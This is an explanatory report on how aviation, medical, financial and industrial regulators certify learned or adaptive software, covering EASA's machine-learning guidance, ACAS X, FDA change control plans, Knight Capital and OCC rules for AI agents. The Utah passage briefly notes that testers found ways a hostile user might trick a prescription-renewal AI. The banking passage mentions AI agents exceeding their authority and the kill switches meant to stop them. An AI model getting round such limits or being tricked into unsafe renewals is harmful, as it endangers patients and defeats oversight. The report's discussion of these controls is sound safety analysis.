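Boeing responded by changing the requirements. The revised MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once each time they indicate a high nose, and never pushes harder than the pilots can counter with the control column. Before the crashes, engineers could have written a rule that one faulty sensor must never cause repeated nose-down commands. A model checker could then have found the fatal sequence, in which the sensor sticks, MCAS pushes the nose down, the pilot corrects and MCAS pushes it down again. But someone would first have had to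 decide that a false reading was dangerous enough to need such a rule.

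## How does aviation treat functions learned from data?

Boeing's engineers could correct MCAS by changing a requirement and then the code that implemented it, but a neural network has no such code. A network that detects other aircraft in a camera image multiplies and adds pixel values in many stages. An automatic training procedure sets the numbers it multiplies by, which are called weights. Aviation regulators have spent several years working out what evidence could replace the link between requirement and code.

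### Where the chain breaks

Suppose a company builds a camera system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. The top-level requirement is easy to write: "The system shall report any aircraft within 3 km." Under DO-178C, engineers would break this down into more detailed requirements until they could trace each one to particular lines of code. But an aircraft is as hard to define in pixels as a pedestrian, so they can't break the requirement down very far.

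EUROCAE and SAE International, which write technical standards for aviation, set out such problems in a joint statement of concerns, *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021). A later presentation by the same committee, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), repeats Vidot and colleagues' point that nobody can trace learned numbers back to requirements, and adds that people cannot directly understand the design either. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) wrote a little more cautiously, in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September, that learned behaviour "may be difficult to describe fully" by passing requirements down from one level to the next.

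Structural coverage fails too, because every image exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a tester could therefore reach 100 per cent coverage with a single picture of an empty sky. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which have an interest in getting such systems approved.

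### Stating where the system must work

EASA has mainly responded so far with a concept paper, a public draft of what it expects from applicants. Issue 2, from March 2024, covers machine learning that assists people (Level 1) or works with them under their oversight (Level 2). EASA calls the paper's objectives usable but not definitive, and can apply them to a particular project while formal rules are pending. The objectives amount to a different kind of traceability, in which engineers link the network to its training data, and the data to the conditions in which the aircraft will fly.

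Those conditions come first. The applicant describes an "operational domain" for the whole system and then a more detailed operational design domain (ODD) for the learned component. The terms can confuse people from the car industry, who use "ODD" for the whole vehicle. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, propose writing both as tables. For the camera system, part of the result might look like this, with invented figures:

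| Operational domain of the system | ODD of the network |
|---|---|
| Other aircraft up to 3 km away | Aircraft at least 12 pixels wide |
| Daylight | Average image brightness from 20% to 90% of the maximum |
| Visibility of at least 5 km | Contrast between aircraft and background of at least 5% |

The first row comes from geometry. A light aircraft with a 10-metre wingspan, 3 km away, spans about 12 pixels in an image 4,000 pixels wide that covers 60 degrees. The ODD should also state how often each value occurs, because a system that flies mostly at noon needs different data from one that flies mostly at dusk.

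An ODD that included an age range would have helped the renewal company. Reviewers would have seen at once that the transcripts contained nobody over 80, and the agent could have referred the 84-year-old as outside its domain. But an ODD only specifies the inputs for which the developer promises correct behaviour, not what that behaviour is, so it could not have shown whether renewing her tablets was right. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the latest version of the concept paper, EASA calls the two domains a "proxy" for traceability, which seems fair.

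### Data, thresholds and generalisation

Developers use the ODD to decide what data to collect. Anyone can check whether the images cover a stated range of brightness, which isn't possible with a phrase like "varying weather conditions". Covering combinations of conditions is harder. If six parameters matter and the developer divides each into five bands, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. Collecting ten images of each would mean more than 150,000 in total, and some combinations, such as low sun with heavy haze, may be rare in flight. EASA also expects developers to check that the labels are correct and to keep separate sets of data for training and testing.

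Next, the developer chooses performance measures and sets a threshold for each, such as the maximum share of aircraft the system may miss and the maximum number of false warnings per hour. The network must meet these thresholds on data not used in its training.

A network can do well on its training images and badly on new ones, so EASA asks for a numerical bound on how well the results generalise. Learning theory supplies a simple one. If training selects one of *N* possible networks using *n* independent images, then with 95 per cent confidence

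true error rate ≤ error rate on those images + √[(ln *N* + ln 20) / 2*n*].

A network with a million 32-bit weights is one of 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible networks, so ln *N* is about 22 million. The company would need about 110 billion training images to bring the last term down to one percentage point. Testing the finished network needs only about 15,000 fresh images, because there is then only one network to consider and ln *N* is zero. Theorists have found tighter bounds than this one, but developers still depend heavily on independent tests. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to combine extensive testing with theoretical analysis.

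Either way, like the 3/*n* rule, the bound holds only if conditions stay the same, and it can hide a high error rate in a small part of the ODD.

Robustness is a separate requirement. A slight change in brightness should not make an aircraft disappear. For an image *x* and a network *F*, the developer can require that

*F*(*x*′) = *F*(*x*) for every image *x*′ that differs from *x* by no more than a stated amount.

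This resembles the invariants that Salay and Czarnecki recommend, and formal methods can sometimes prove it for all the altered images.

### From the trained network to the aircraft

Developers usually train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on much smaller ones in the aircraft. The conversion can change the network's outputs, so EASA wants evidence that the converted network performs no worse. Engineers then treat the resulting software and hardware much like any other, under standards such as DO-178C. If they later change the hardware, they have to work out which evidence to produce again.

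Monitoring continues after a system enters service. EASA's September paper suggests that authorities ask how an operator will detect falling performance, misuse, and drift, the gradual movement of inputs away from the training data. The concept paper also calls for recordings that investigators can use after an accident.

*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) tests EASA's objectives on ADIMA, an experimental system that identifies which LED is plugged into an aircraft's computer. ADIMA measures how the voltage changes with the current. One network compresses the measurements and then reconstructs them, and a poor reconstruction suggests that the device is unlike those in the training data. If the reconstruction is good enough, a second network identifies the LED. The first check matters because treating some other device as an LED could start a fire.

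Luettig and colleagues followed EASA's process and met key objectives, though many others did not apply because they concern human users. Their open questions include how to validate requirements that come from data and how much verification is sufficient. The trial involved LEDs, whose simple electrical behaviour engineers can measure in a laboratory, so it provides little evidence about detecting aircraft through haze with a camera.

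### The draft standard and its limits

Most companies would rather follow an agreed standard than negotiate each project with a regulator. EUROCAE and SAE are writing one for machine learning, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Its basic unit is the "machine learning constituent", which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need to run. Engineers assess the constituent as a single unit, and it can be used alongside conventional components or form part of one. Under the draft, the constituent has its own requirements, which must be validated before the design goes ahead and verified afterwards.

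The first issue covers only supervised learning, in which people label each training example with the right answer, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. It goes no higher than DAL C, the level for failures whose worst effect is "major", because the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. EASA also will not initially accept learned components at those two levels, because experience is limited and there are no accepted assurance techniques for them.

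SAE's first ballot on the draft, which closed in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The delay matters to EASA, which wanted the standard in time for its own rules. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model. The FAA would rather evaluate the model they deploy, with requirements on properties such as expected error, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data covers the valid inputs. The objection is reasonable, since a careful process can still produce a poor network, but testing the finished network requires good data, which the process has to supply.

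EASA's binding rules are at an earlier stage. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications that would apply the EU AI Act's requirements to aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2, and leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later. The comment period closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb reported that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

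Reinforcement learning is hard to fit into this framework because its training examples have no labels. A program tries actions in a simulator and learns which ones lead to high scores, so a reviewer has to judge the scoring and the simulator as well as the data. In June 2026 EASA proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper (EASA, 2026), which extends its guidance to reinforcement learning and to Level 3 systems, where a person may supervise from a distance or not at all. The standards committee plans to finish a study of what ED-324 lacks for reinforcement learning by June 2027.

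Language models raise other difficulties. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model usually cannot inspect the training data, let alone show that it is complete, and no obvious list of ranges describes every message a user might type. The mefby post says that Issue 3 allows some use of off-the-shelf language models, with strict limits on how critical their tasks may be and careful evaluation of their performance. The renewal agent's developer could meet those conditions more easily than a requirement to document every source of training data.

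### ACAS X, a table computed from an objective

Reviewers have some experience with behaviour that nobody wrote rule by rule. For ACAS X, the successor to TCAS II, engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory had a computer work out the advice to pilots. They described each situation to it using variables such as the aircraft's relative height, their climb rates and the time until they pass. They also gave it a model of how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave, and a penalty for each bad outcome, with a much larger penalty for a near-collision than for an unnecessary alert.

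The computer then calculated a score for every action *a* in every situation *s*:

score(*s*, *a*) = cost(*s*, *a*) + Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × lowest score available in *s*′.

The sum runs over the situations *s*′ that might come next, weighted by their probabilities. The calculation works backwards from the moment the aircraft pass each other. In flight, the system looks up the current situation in the resulting table and chooses the action with the lowest score.

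Suppose a near-collision carries a penalty of 10,000, an alert carries a penalty of 10, and an alert makes a near-collision ten times less likely. If the risk without an alert is 1 in 2,000, the expected penalty is 5 for staying silent and 10.5 for alerting, so the system stays silent. If the risk is 1 in 200, the expected penalties are 50 and 15, so it alerts. These penalties are invented, but they show that a reviewer can question the objective directly, for example by asking whether a near-collision should count as a thousand times worse than an alert.

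A correctly computed table can still give bad advice if the model or the costs are wrong, so the designers simulated very large numbers of encounters and adjusted the costs when they disliked the results. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) proves in which positions a given piece of advice would keep two aircraft apart, under stated assumptions about how the aircraft move. The table has no written rules to inspect, but its advice can be checked against this separate definition of safe advice. The paper reports cases where the advice of a version of ACAS X then in development conflicted with the theorem.

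Werner and colleagues explain that the table is so large that it is hard to store on certified aircraft computers, so researchers have tried to replace it with neural networks. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016) cut storage by a factor of about 1,000, and the network performed about as well as the table in simulations. But the compression loses information, so a network can give different advice from the table in some situations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) developed a program called Reluplex to prove properties of such networks, and applied it to 45 prototypes for a drone version of ACAS X. It proved some properties, found counterexamples to others and ran out of time on a few. Each network had only 300 hidden neurons, far fewer than a typical vision system.

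These networks are easier to check than the camera system because the table contains the right answer for every situation stored in it. A program can compare the network with the table entry by entry and find each disagreement. Werner and colleagues describe a hybrid design called Safety Net, which saves memory while keeping the data correct. A developer can't make the same comparison for a network that recognises aircraft, because nobody has a table of the right answer for every possible image.

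### Approvals so far

No regulator appears to have announced a certificate for a safety-critical learned function by late 2026. In October 2024, EASA's AI programme manager had said that the agency's framework would allow certification of a Level 1 system in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*).

The leading candidate was a real version of the camera system, built by the Swiss company Daedalean as PilotEye for aeroplanes and Ailumina Vista for helicopters, both aimed at DAL C. AIN (2025) reported that by June 2025 EASA and the FAA had completed two of four audits, and that Daedalean expected certification by the end of the year. In October 2025 AOPA, an American pilots' association, wrote that regulators had still not certified any safety-critical AI for civil aviation. The defence company Destinus (2026) announced in January that it had bought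 Daedalean, and called Daedalean's technology "certified" without naming an approval. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, from July 2026, still treats safety-critical uses as a challenge ahead.

The FAA has made more progress with a less critical function. Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude, to replace an algorithm that needed much more computation. Pilots can ignore the recommendation, so the function is only DAL D. Collins described the network's ODD, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed in a formal issue paper on how such evidence could satisfy its requirements. Although the network was only one part of a larger system, the FAA did not relax those requirements. The issue paper settles what Collins has to show but does not certify the product.

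## How do medical reviewers approve a system that will change?

The draft aviation standard for machine learning covers only models that stop learning before they enter service. Makers of medical software often want to retrain a model as new patient data arrives, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some of these changes in advance. The manufacturer must first describe what it may change and how it will test the result.

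### What a device reviewer expects

A reviewer starts with the intended use, which states what the device does and for whom. FDA (2026) published the few-line intended use of SmartGuard, Medtronic's insulin pump software, with its January clearance letter. SmartGuard adjusts the pump's steady flow of insulin and adds extra doses, called boluses, based on readings from a glucose sensor. It is for people aged seven or over with type 1 diabetes and for adults with type 2 diabetes who need insulin.

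The manufacturer also analyses the risks, usually following the standard ISO 14971. Engineers list the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe the resulting harm would be, choose controls, and verify that the controls work. They then judge whether the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Under IEC 62304, the standard for medical software, they turn the controls into software requirements and link each requirement to tests. The standard grades software from A, where a failure cannot injure anyone, to C, where it could kill or seriously injure someone.

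One hazard for an insulin controller is a faulty sensor that reads too high, which could lead the controller to give too much insulin. A cap on automatic doses could control this hazard, and the requirement would state the maximum units per hour. A tester could then feed the software falsely high readings for several hours and compare each hour's dose with the cap.

This is much harder for a chatbot that answers any question about diabetes. Its developer can write a narrow intended use, but the model may still answer questions outside it. If a patient who has missed a dose asks whether to take two, a careless "yes" could be dangerous. The developer cannot list every harmful sentence the model might produce, let alone estimate how often each would occur. A requirement such as "shall not give unsafe dosing advice" does not define "unsafe". Testing is also difficult, because a good answer to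 one wording of a question is weak evidence that the model will answer another wording well. A developer who rents the model from another company may also find that the supplier has replaced it.

### The predetermined change control plan

Manufacturers normally need a new FDA submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A 2022 law exempts changes made under an authorised "predetermined change control plan". The law applies to all devices, but FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) deals specifically with AI. The December 2024 version of that guidance describes the plan's three parts in detail.

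*The description of modifications* lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA wants the list limited to a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. A change might improve the device's measured performance, let it accept the same kind of data from a new source, or adapt it to a subgroup of its existing patients. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software will make the changes automatically, and whether every device will get the same version. All changes must stay within the device's intended use.

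*The modification protocol* covers data, retraining, performance evaluation and the release of updates. The manufacturer keeps test data separate from training data and sets the acceptance criteria in advance. If a modified model fails a criterion because of the change itself, the manufacturer must record the failure and must not release the change.

The FDA expects manufacturers to compare each new model with both the original device and the previous version, which prevents a gradual decline in performance. If each model only had to come within one percentage point of the previous version, a device that detected 90 per cent of cases could fall to 80 per cent after ten updates, even though every update had passed.

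*The impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, then of all the changes together. For example, an alarm might remain safe if engineers either raised its threshold or let it use a noisier sensor, but miss too many emergencies if they did both.

A table links every planned change to the methods for testing it, which gives the reviewer traceability for updates that do not yet exist. The FDA illustrates the boundary of a plan with invented devices:

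| Device | Change within the plan | Change outside the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for patients who become unstable in intensive care | Retraining that reduces false alarms and keeps sensitivity within a set margin of the original | A claim that the retrained model can also predict instability before it starts |
| Software that analyses photographs of skin lesions | Use on smartphones whose cameras meet a stated minimum | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients instead of clinicians |
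| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition, tested as planned | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |

The intensive-care alarm shows how strict this is. The retrained model had gained a useful ability, but the manufacturer still needed a new submission to advertise it because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

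The sensitivity margin also determines how much test data the manufacturer needs. Say the original alarm detects 90 per cent of episodes, the margin is two percentage points, and the retrained model also detects 90 per cent of the *n* episodes in its test. Treating the original figure as exact, the 95 per cent margin of error has to satisfy

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / *n*) ≤ 0.02,

so the test needs about 860 episodes. A smaller test could leave open the possibility that the new model had fallen below 88 per cent.

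If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the FDA would generally consider the device "adulterated and misbranded", which can lead to seizure or a court order. But the plan specifies permitted changes to the device, and limits the device's behaviour only indirectly. The retrained alarm could miss some patients the original would have caught, as long as it caught enough others. The FDA therefore asks manufacturers which high-risk subgroups they will evaluate separately.

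Most manufacturers of AI devices have not used these plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 28 plans among 168 devices authorised in 2024, or one in six.

### Two plans in use

Fibresolve is AI software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes how its developers retrained it under a plan the FDA had authorised along with the original device. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of other patients it correctly rules out). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. Before release, the developers also had to show that the new version was not meaningfully worse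 for particular subgroups.

The FDA authorised Medtronic's plan for SmartGuard in August 2025, and the plan has allowed a different kind of change. Medtronic used it to test the software with a new pump and with Abbott's Instinct glucose sensor. To offer SmartGuard to people with type 2 diabetes, Medtronic made a new submission with clinical trial data. The FDA cleared an updated plan in July 2026 (FDA, 2026), and the only planned change in Medtronic's public summary is connecting the software to future compatible devices.

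### Insulin doses within fixed limits

SmartGuard adapts continually to each patient, so nobody can list every dose in advance. Reviewers approved it anyway because they could check limits on its behaviour and clinical evidence of its effects.

The FDA classes SmartGuard as an "interoperable automated glycemic controller". *QJI · Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller*, a guide by the consultancy Innolitics, explains that such a controller calculates doses and sends commands to a separate pump, which must receive, carry out and confirm them. All devices in the category must meet "special controls", which are requirements written for that type of device. The manufacturer must supply clinical data for the intended use, test whether people can operate the system safely, and specify which sensors and pumps may connect to it. It must also show that treatment stays safe if the connection fails,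 and that the system records critical events and their times.

These rules do not set one maximum dose for every controller. The manufacturer proposes its own limits, and the FDA reviews them. Medtronic's include the following:

| Aspect of treatment | Limit |
|---|---|
| Glucose target | 100, 110 or 120 mg/dL, or a temporary 150 mg/dL for up to 24 hours |
| Total daily insulin | 8 to 250 units |
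| Time between adjustments | Five minutes |
| Data needed before automatic dosing starts | Five consecutive hours of insulin delivery history, at least two days of daily totals, and valid sensor and blood readings |

Patients remain responsible for requesting doses at meals. If certain conditions arise, SmartGuard switches to a limited flow of insulin or leaves automatic mode.

A companion program, Predictive Low Glucose, suspends insulin for patients who control their own doses. The patient's low limit, *L*, can be from 50 to 90 mg/dL. The program can suspend insulin when the current reading is at or below *L*, or when it predicts that the reading will be at or below *L* in 30 minutes. Each suspension lasts between 30 minutes and two hours unless the patient ends it sooner. The two-hour limit matters because a person with type 1 diabetes who goes without insulin for long can become dangerously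 ill. A separate program could check every suspension against the time limits using a log of readings and pump commands.

Limits like these can rule out some dangerous behaviour, but they cannot show that doses within them help patients, so Medtronic also ran trials. In the later phase of its type 2 study, 302 adults kept their glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 85.4 per cent of the time, and nobody reported a serious adverse event caused by the device. By the 3/*n* rule, up to about 1 per cent of similar patients could still suffer such an event over the same period. The study also had no separate control group, so it is stronger evidence that the system works acceptably than that it outperforms another treatment.

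### A public specification for infusion pumps

The FDA has also helped write a specification that any manufacturer could use. It received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps between 2005 and 2009, and software defects were among the recurring problems. Its researchers worked with computer scientists at the University of Pennsylvania on the Generic Infusion Pump project, which published safety requirements and a state-machine model. The best-known version covers pumps that let patients give themselves painkillers by pressing a button.

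One requirement was that the pump must never give a bolus while it is signalling an alarm. In logic, this is

at every moment, ¬(bolus ∧ alarm).

Researchers translated the model into the input language of a model checker, verified it against requirements of this kind, and generated code from it. Requirements about the physical pump, such as flow accuracy, still needed tests on real hardware.

In 2010 the FDA offered the model and requirements to manufacturers as a free starting point, but it never made them compulsory. Its 2014 guidance on infusion pumps recommended that each manufacturer submit an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence that its own pump is safe. The generic model remained in use mainly as a test problem for researchers. A group at Kansas State University later developed a more detailed specification called the Open PCA Pump. Manufacturers with existing designs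 probably had little reason to rebuild them around someone else's model when the FDA would accept a different kind of evidence.

### Generative AI at the FDA

The FDA has not published a comparable specification for language models. *From Bench to Bedside* describes 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, in which the agency asks for risk assessments, data management and validation before a product goes on sale. It also discusses plans for detecting drift once the product is in use.

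The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI in medical devices in November 2024 and its use in mental health a year later. In a presentation on the subject, FDA staff said that a generative AI product might need a new device category with its own special controls, possibly including a plan for monitoring performance. The equivalent rules for insulin controllers could refer to glucose readings and pump commands, but someone would have to define a harmful reply before writing such rules for a therapy chatbot.

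### Results from the Utah pilot

Doctronic's software renews prescriptions under Utah's waiver, outside the usual device process. Federal law would not normally allow this, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The pilot excludes controlled substances, pain and ADHD drugs, and injectables. Pharmacists can see which renewals came from the AI and refer any of them to a Doctronic physician, according to Healthesystems.

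After five months, physicians were still checking every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. TechTarget reports that the software recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and passed the rest to a physician. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals. Without their review, renewals they disagreed with would have gone to the pharmacy in roughly six or seven of every 100 cases.

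That agreement rate is well below the 99.2 per cent that Doctronic reported from urgent-care visits in its application, although the tasks were different. A disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that the renewal was dangerous. Two physicians might also disagree about the same patient, and the state would need to know how often they do to interpret the 9 per cent. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has begun an independent review.

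Security testers from outside the company found potential weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit to trick the software. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy concluded that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to "typical users". That is reassuring about ordinary patients, but it does not address the hostile users the testers were concerned about.

The Utah Medical Board (2026) objected more broadly that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, because someone who keeps renewing without reassessment may stay on an outdated or less effective treatment "for months or years". The software's screening questions meet part of this objection, but the software still has to recognise patients who need a different treatment and refer them. Five months of agreement with physicians is too short a record to show whether it does this reliably.

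## Can enforced limits stand in for a full specification in finance and infrastructure?

Medtronic could not list every dose its insulin software would give, but it could submit limits on those doses for the FDA to review. Stockbrokers, chemical companies and aircraft makers use a similar design. A complicated decision-maker, such as a trading algorithm or a neural network, chooses what to do. A much simpler program or device compares each choice, or its effects, with a written limit and intervenes if necessary. The decision-maker must not be able to change the limit.

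Only the simple part then needs a complete specification. For a trading algorithm, it might be a single condition:

send an order only if its value ≤ $1 million and total exposure, including this order, ≤ $50 million.

A reviewer can check that a program enforces this without knowing why the algorithm wants to trade.

### Limits on trading orders

The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, introduced Rule 15c3-5 in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The rule applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange. Their controls must block any order that would take a customer or the broker over a credit or capital limit, has a price or size outside set bounds, or appears to duplicate another order. Brokers choose these limits themselves and must keep control of them even when customers send orders straight to the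 exchange. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, is more detailed:

| Control | What it does |
|---|---|
| Price collar | Blocks or cancels orders with prices outside a set range |
| Maximum order value and volume | Keeps unusually large orders out of the market |
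| Message limit | Caps the number of orders, changes and cancellations |
| Execution throttle | Disables a strategy after a set number of repeats, until a designated employee re-enables it |
| Kill function | Cancels any or all unexecuted orders immediately |

Firms must also test their algorithms away from the live market and set limits on each new one's orders and positions before releasing it. Once a year, they check that their systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. Alerts about disorderly trading must appear within five seconds. If a firm lets clients trade through its connection, the clients' orders must stay within limits that only the firm can change.

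### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a software fault at the American broker Knight Capital caused a loss of more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how it happened. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and send them to exchanges. Its servers still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had a counter that made it stop once a parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the flag that had activated Power Peg, but a technician missed one of the eight servers.

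From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending child orders without stopping. Engineers looked for the cause while the system kept trading, and at one point removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg there too.

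In 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without having them. The SEC found several controls missing:

| Missing control | Consequence |
|---|---|
| A comparison of the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it | SMARS kept trading for customers whose orders were already full |
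| A capital limit for the whole firm that could block orders | An account with a nominal limit of $2 million kept accumulating unwanted shares |
| A second person to check the installation | Nobody noticed the missed server |
| Instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system | Engineers experimented on a live system |

Knight had a monitoring program, but it showed positions only after the trades had happened, and it lagged when the market was busy. It also didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them. Knight also had a price control, which blocked orders more than 9.5 per cent away from the market price. But price was not the problem, and the control did not apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened.

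One simple rule would have stopped the fault almost immediately:

shares in all child orders sent, minus any cancelled ≤ shares in the parent order.

A program can enforce a capital limit without any information about Power Peg. Power Peg's own counter had done a similar job, but it was part of the software it was meant to restrain, and Knight disabled it by accident. A separate capital limit would have greatly reduced the loss, though it would not have prevented the fault. Knight lost about 7 per cent of the value of its unwanted positions. At the same percentage, a $100 million limit on those positions would have kept the loss to about $7 million.

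Knight had reviewed its controls the year before. Staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011 another Knight system traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million, and the firm fixed only that system. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but the SEC did not accept this as certifying that the controls complied. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) had brought under the rule. A review that started from hazards and traced each one to a control would have had a much better chance of finding the gap.

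### Warnings that a trader can dismiss

In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The trader dismissed a pop-up containing 711 warnings, and an algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. Share prices across the Nordic countries fell sharply for a few minutes.

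The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) reviewed firms' controls after the crash. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) distinguishes between "soft blocks", which warn a trader and can be overridden, and "hard blocks", which a trader must not be able to override, even with someone else's consent. Traders also should not be able to get round a hard block by splitting a large order. ESMA recommends building hard blocks into the algorithm's code where possible. This protects the blocks from traders, but Knight's experience with the counter suggests also keeping a copy outside that code.

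RTS 6 lets a firm submit an order that its controls have blocked, but only in exceptional cases and for a specific trade. Risk management staff must verify the decision and a designated person must authorise it, so the person or program placing the order cannot grant the exception.

Under the European rules, limits do not replace testing. An algorithm can change a great deal while its limits stay the same, and ESMA says firms should consider testing again after changes such as retraining a machine-learning component. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a large untested change.

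### Proving the rules of a trading venue

Nobody can specify the correct trade for an algorithm that trades for profit, but an exchange matches buyers with sellers according to published rules, which a specification can cover completely. In 2015 Grant Passmore and Denis Ignatovich, founders of a company that sells verification software, translated the rules of a private trading venue run by the bank UBS into logic. Their program found that the venue's priority rules could be circular, with order A ranked ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. No queue can satisfy all three rankings, so which customer traded first could depend on how the software happened to sort the orders.

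In 2022, Mohit Garg and Suneel Sarswat proved that three natural properties of the continuous auction, which most stock exchanges use, completely determine which trades should result from any sequence of orders. They also built a checker, backed by a computer-checked proof, that reads an exchange's logs and detects any trades that violate these properties. Logs are excellent evidence here because they can be compared with a full specification. But the checker only checks the exchange's conduct, so it would not flag a manipulative order that the exchange matched correctly.

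### Guidance for banks' models and agents

Banks also depend on models that estimate quantities, such as the chance that a borrower will default. From 2011, American supervisors used a document called SR 11-7 to ask banks to validate their models and have independent experts challenge them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew it in April through *Model Risk Management* (2026).

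The replacement, SR 26-2, is the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with the OCC and a third agency. It still emphasises expert challenge and comparing a model's predictions with actual outcomes. It applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank simply for departing from it. It excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves each bank to work out suitable controls for them.

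SR 26-2 also excludes fixed rules that aren't based on statistical, economic or financial theory. If a bank lets an AI agent make payments and adds a program that blocks any payment over $10,000, the guidance would not cover the agent and probably would not cover the program either.

In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for generative AI and agents, which it calls "Super Intelligence", the US government's new term. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists controls familiar to stockbrokers, including rate limits, circuit breakers, kill switches and tested fallbacks. Under the framework, scrutiny depends more on an action's consequences than on how sophisticated the technology is. A simple agent that can move money may therefore deserve stricter limits than an advanced one that drafts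 memos. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that validating such a system once may not be enough, because its behaviour can change with a new prompt or a supplier's update.

The framework creates no new requirements for banks, but American regulators are already asking what stops agents from exceeding their authority and how banks can shut them down, according to a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Greenberg Traurig advises banks to write down "in testable terms" what each system may do, what needs approval and when it must pass a case to a person. A bank that followed this advice would have the beginnings of a behavioural specification.

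### Safety functions in industrial plants

Chemical plants have used separate safety systems for decades. The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems across industry, and IEC 61511 applies it to processes such as refining. Before building the system, engineers write a safety requirements specification that lists, for each hazard, what the system measures, the value at which it acts, what it does and how quickly. The specification also defines the safe state, the assurance level (SIL) and how often someone must test the equipment.

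Engineers often summarise the logic in a cause-and-effect table. This invented one is for a heated chemical reactor:

| Cause | Stop feeding ingredients | Shut off heating | Open emergency cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature above 180 °C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stirrer stops | Yes | Yes | No |
| Liquid level above 90% | Yes | No | No |

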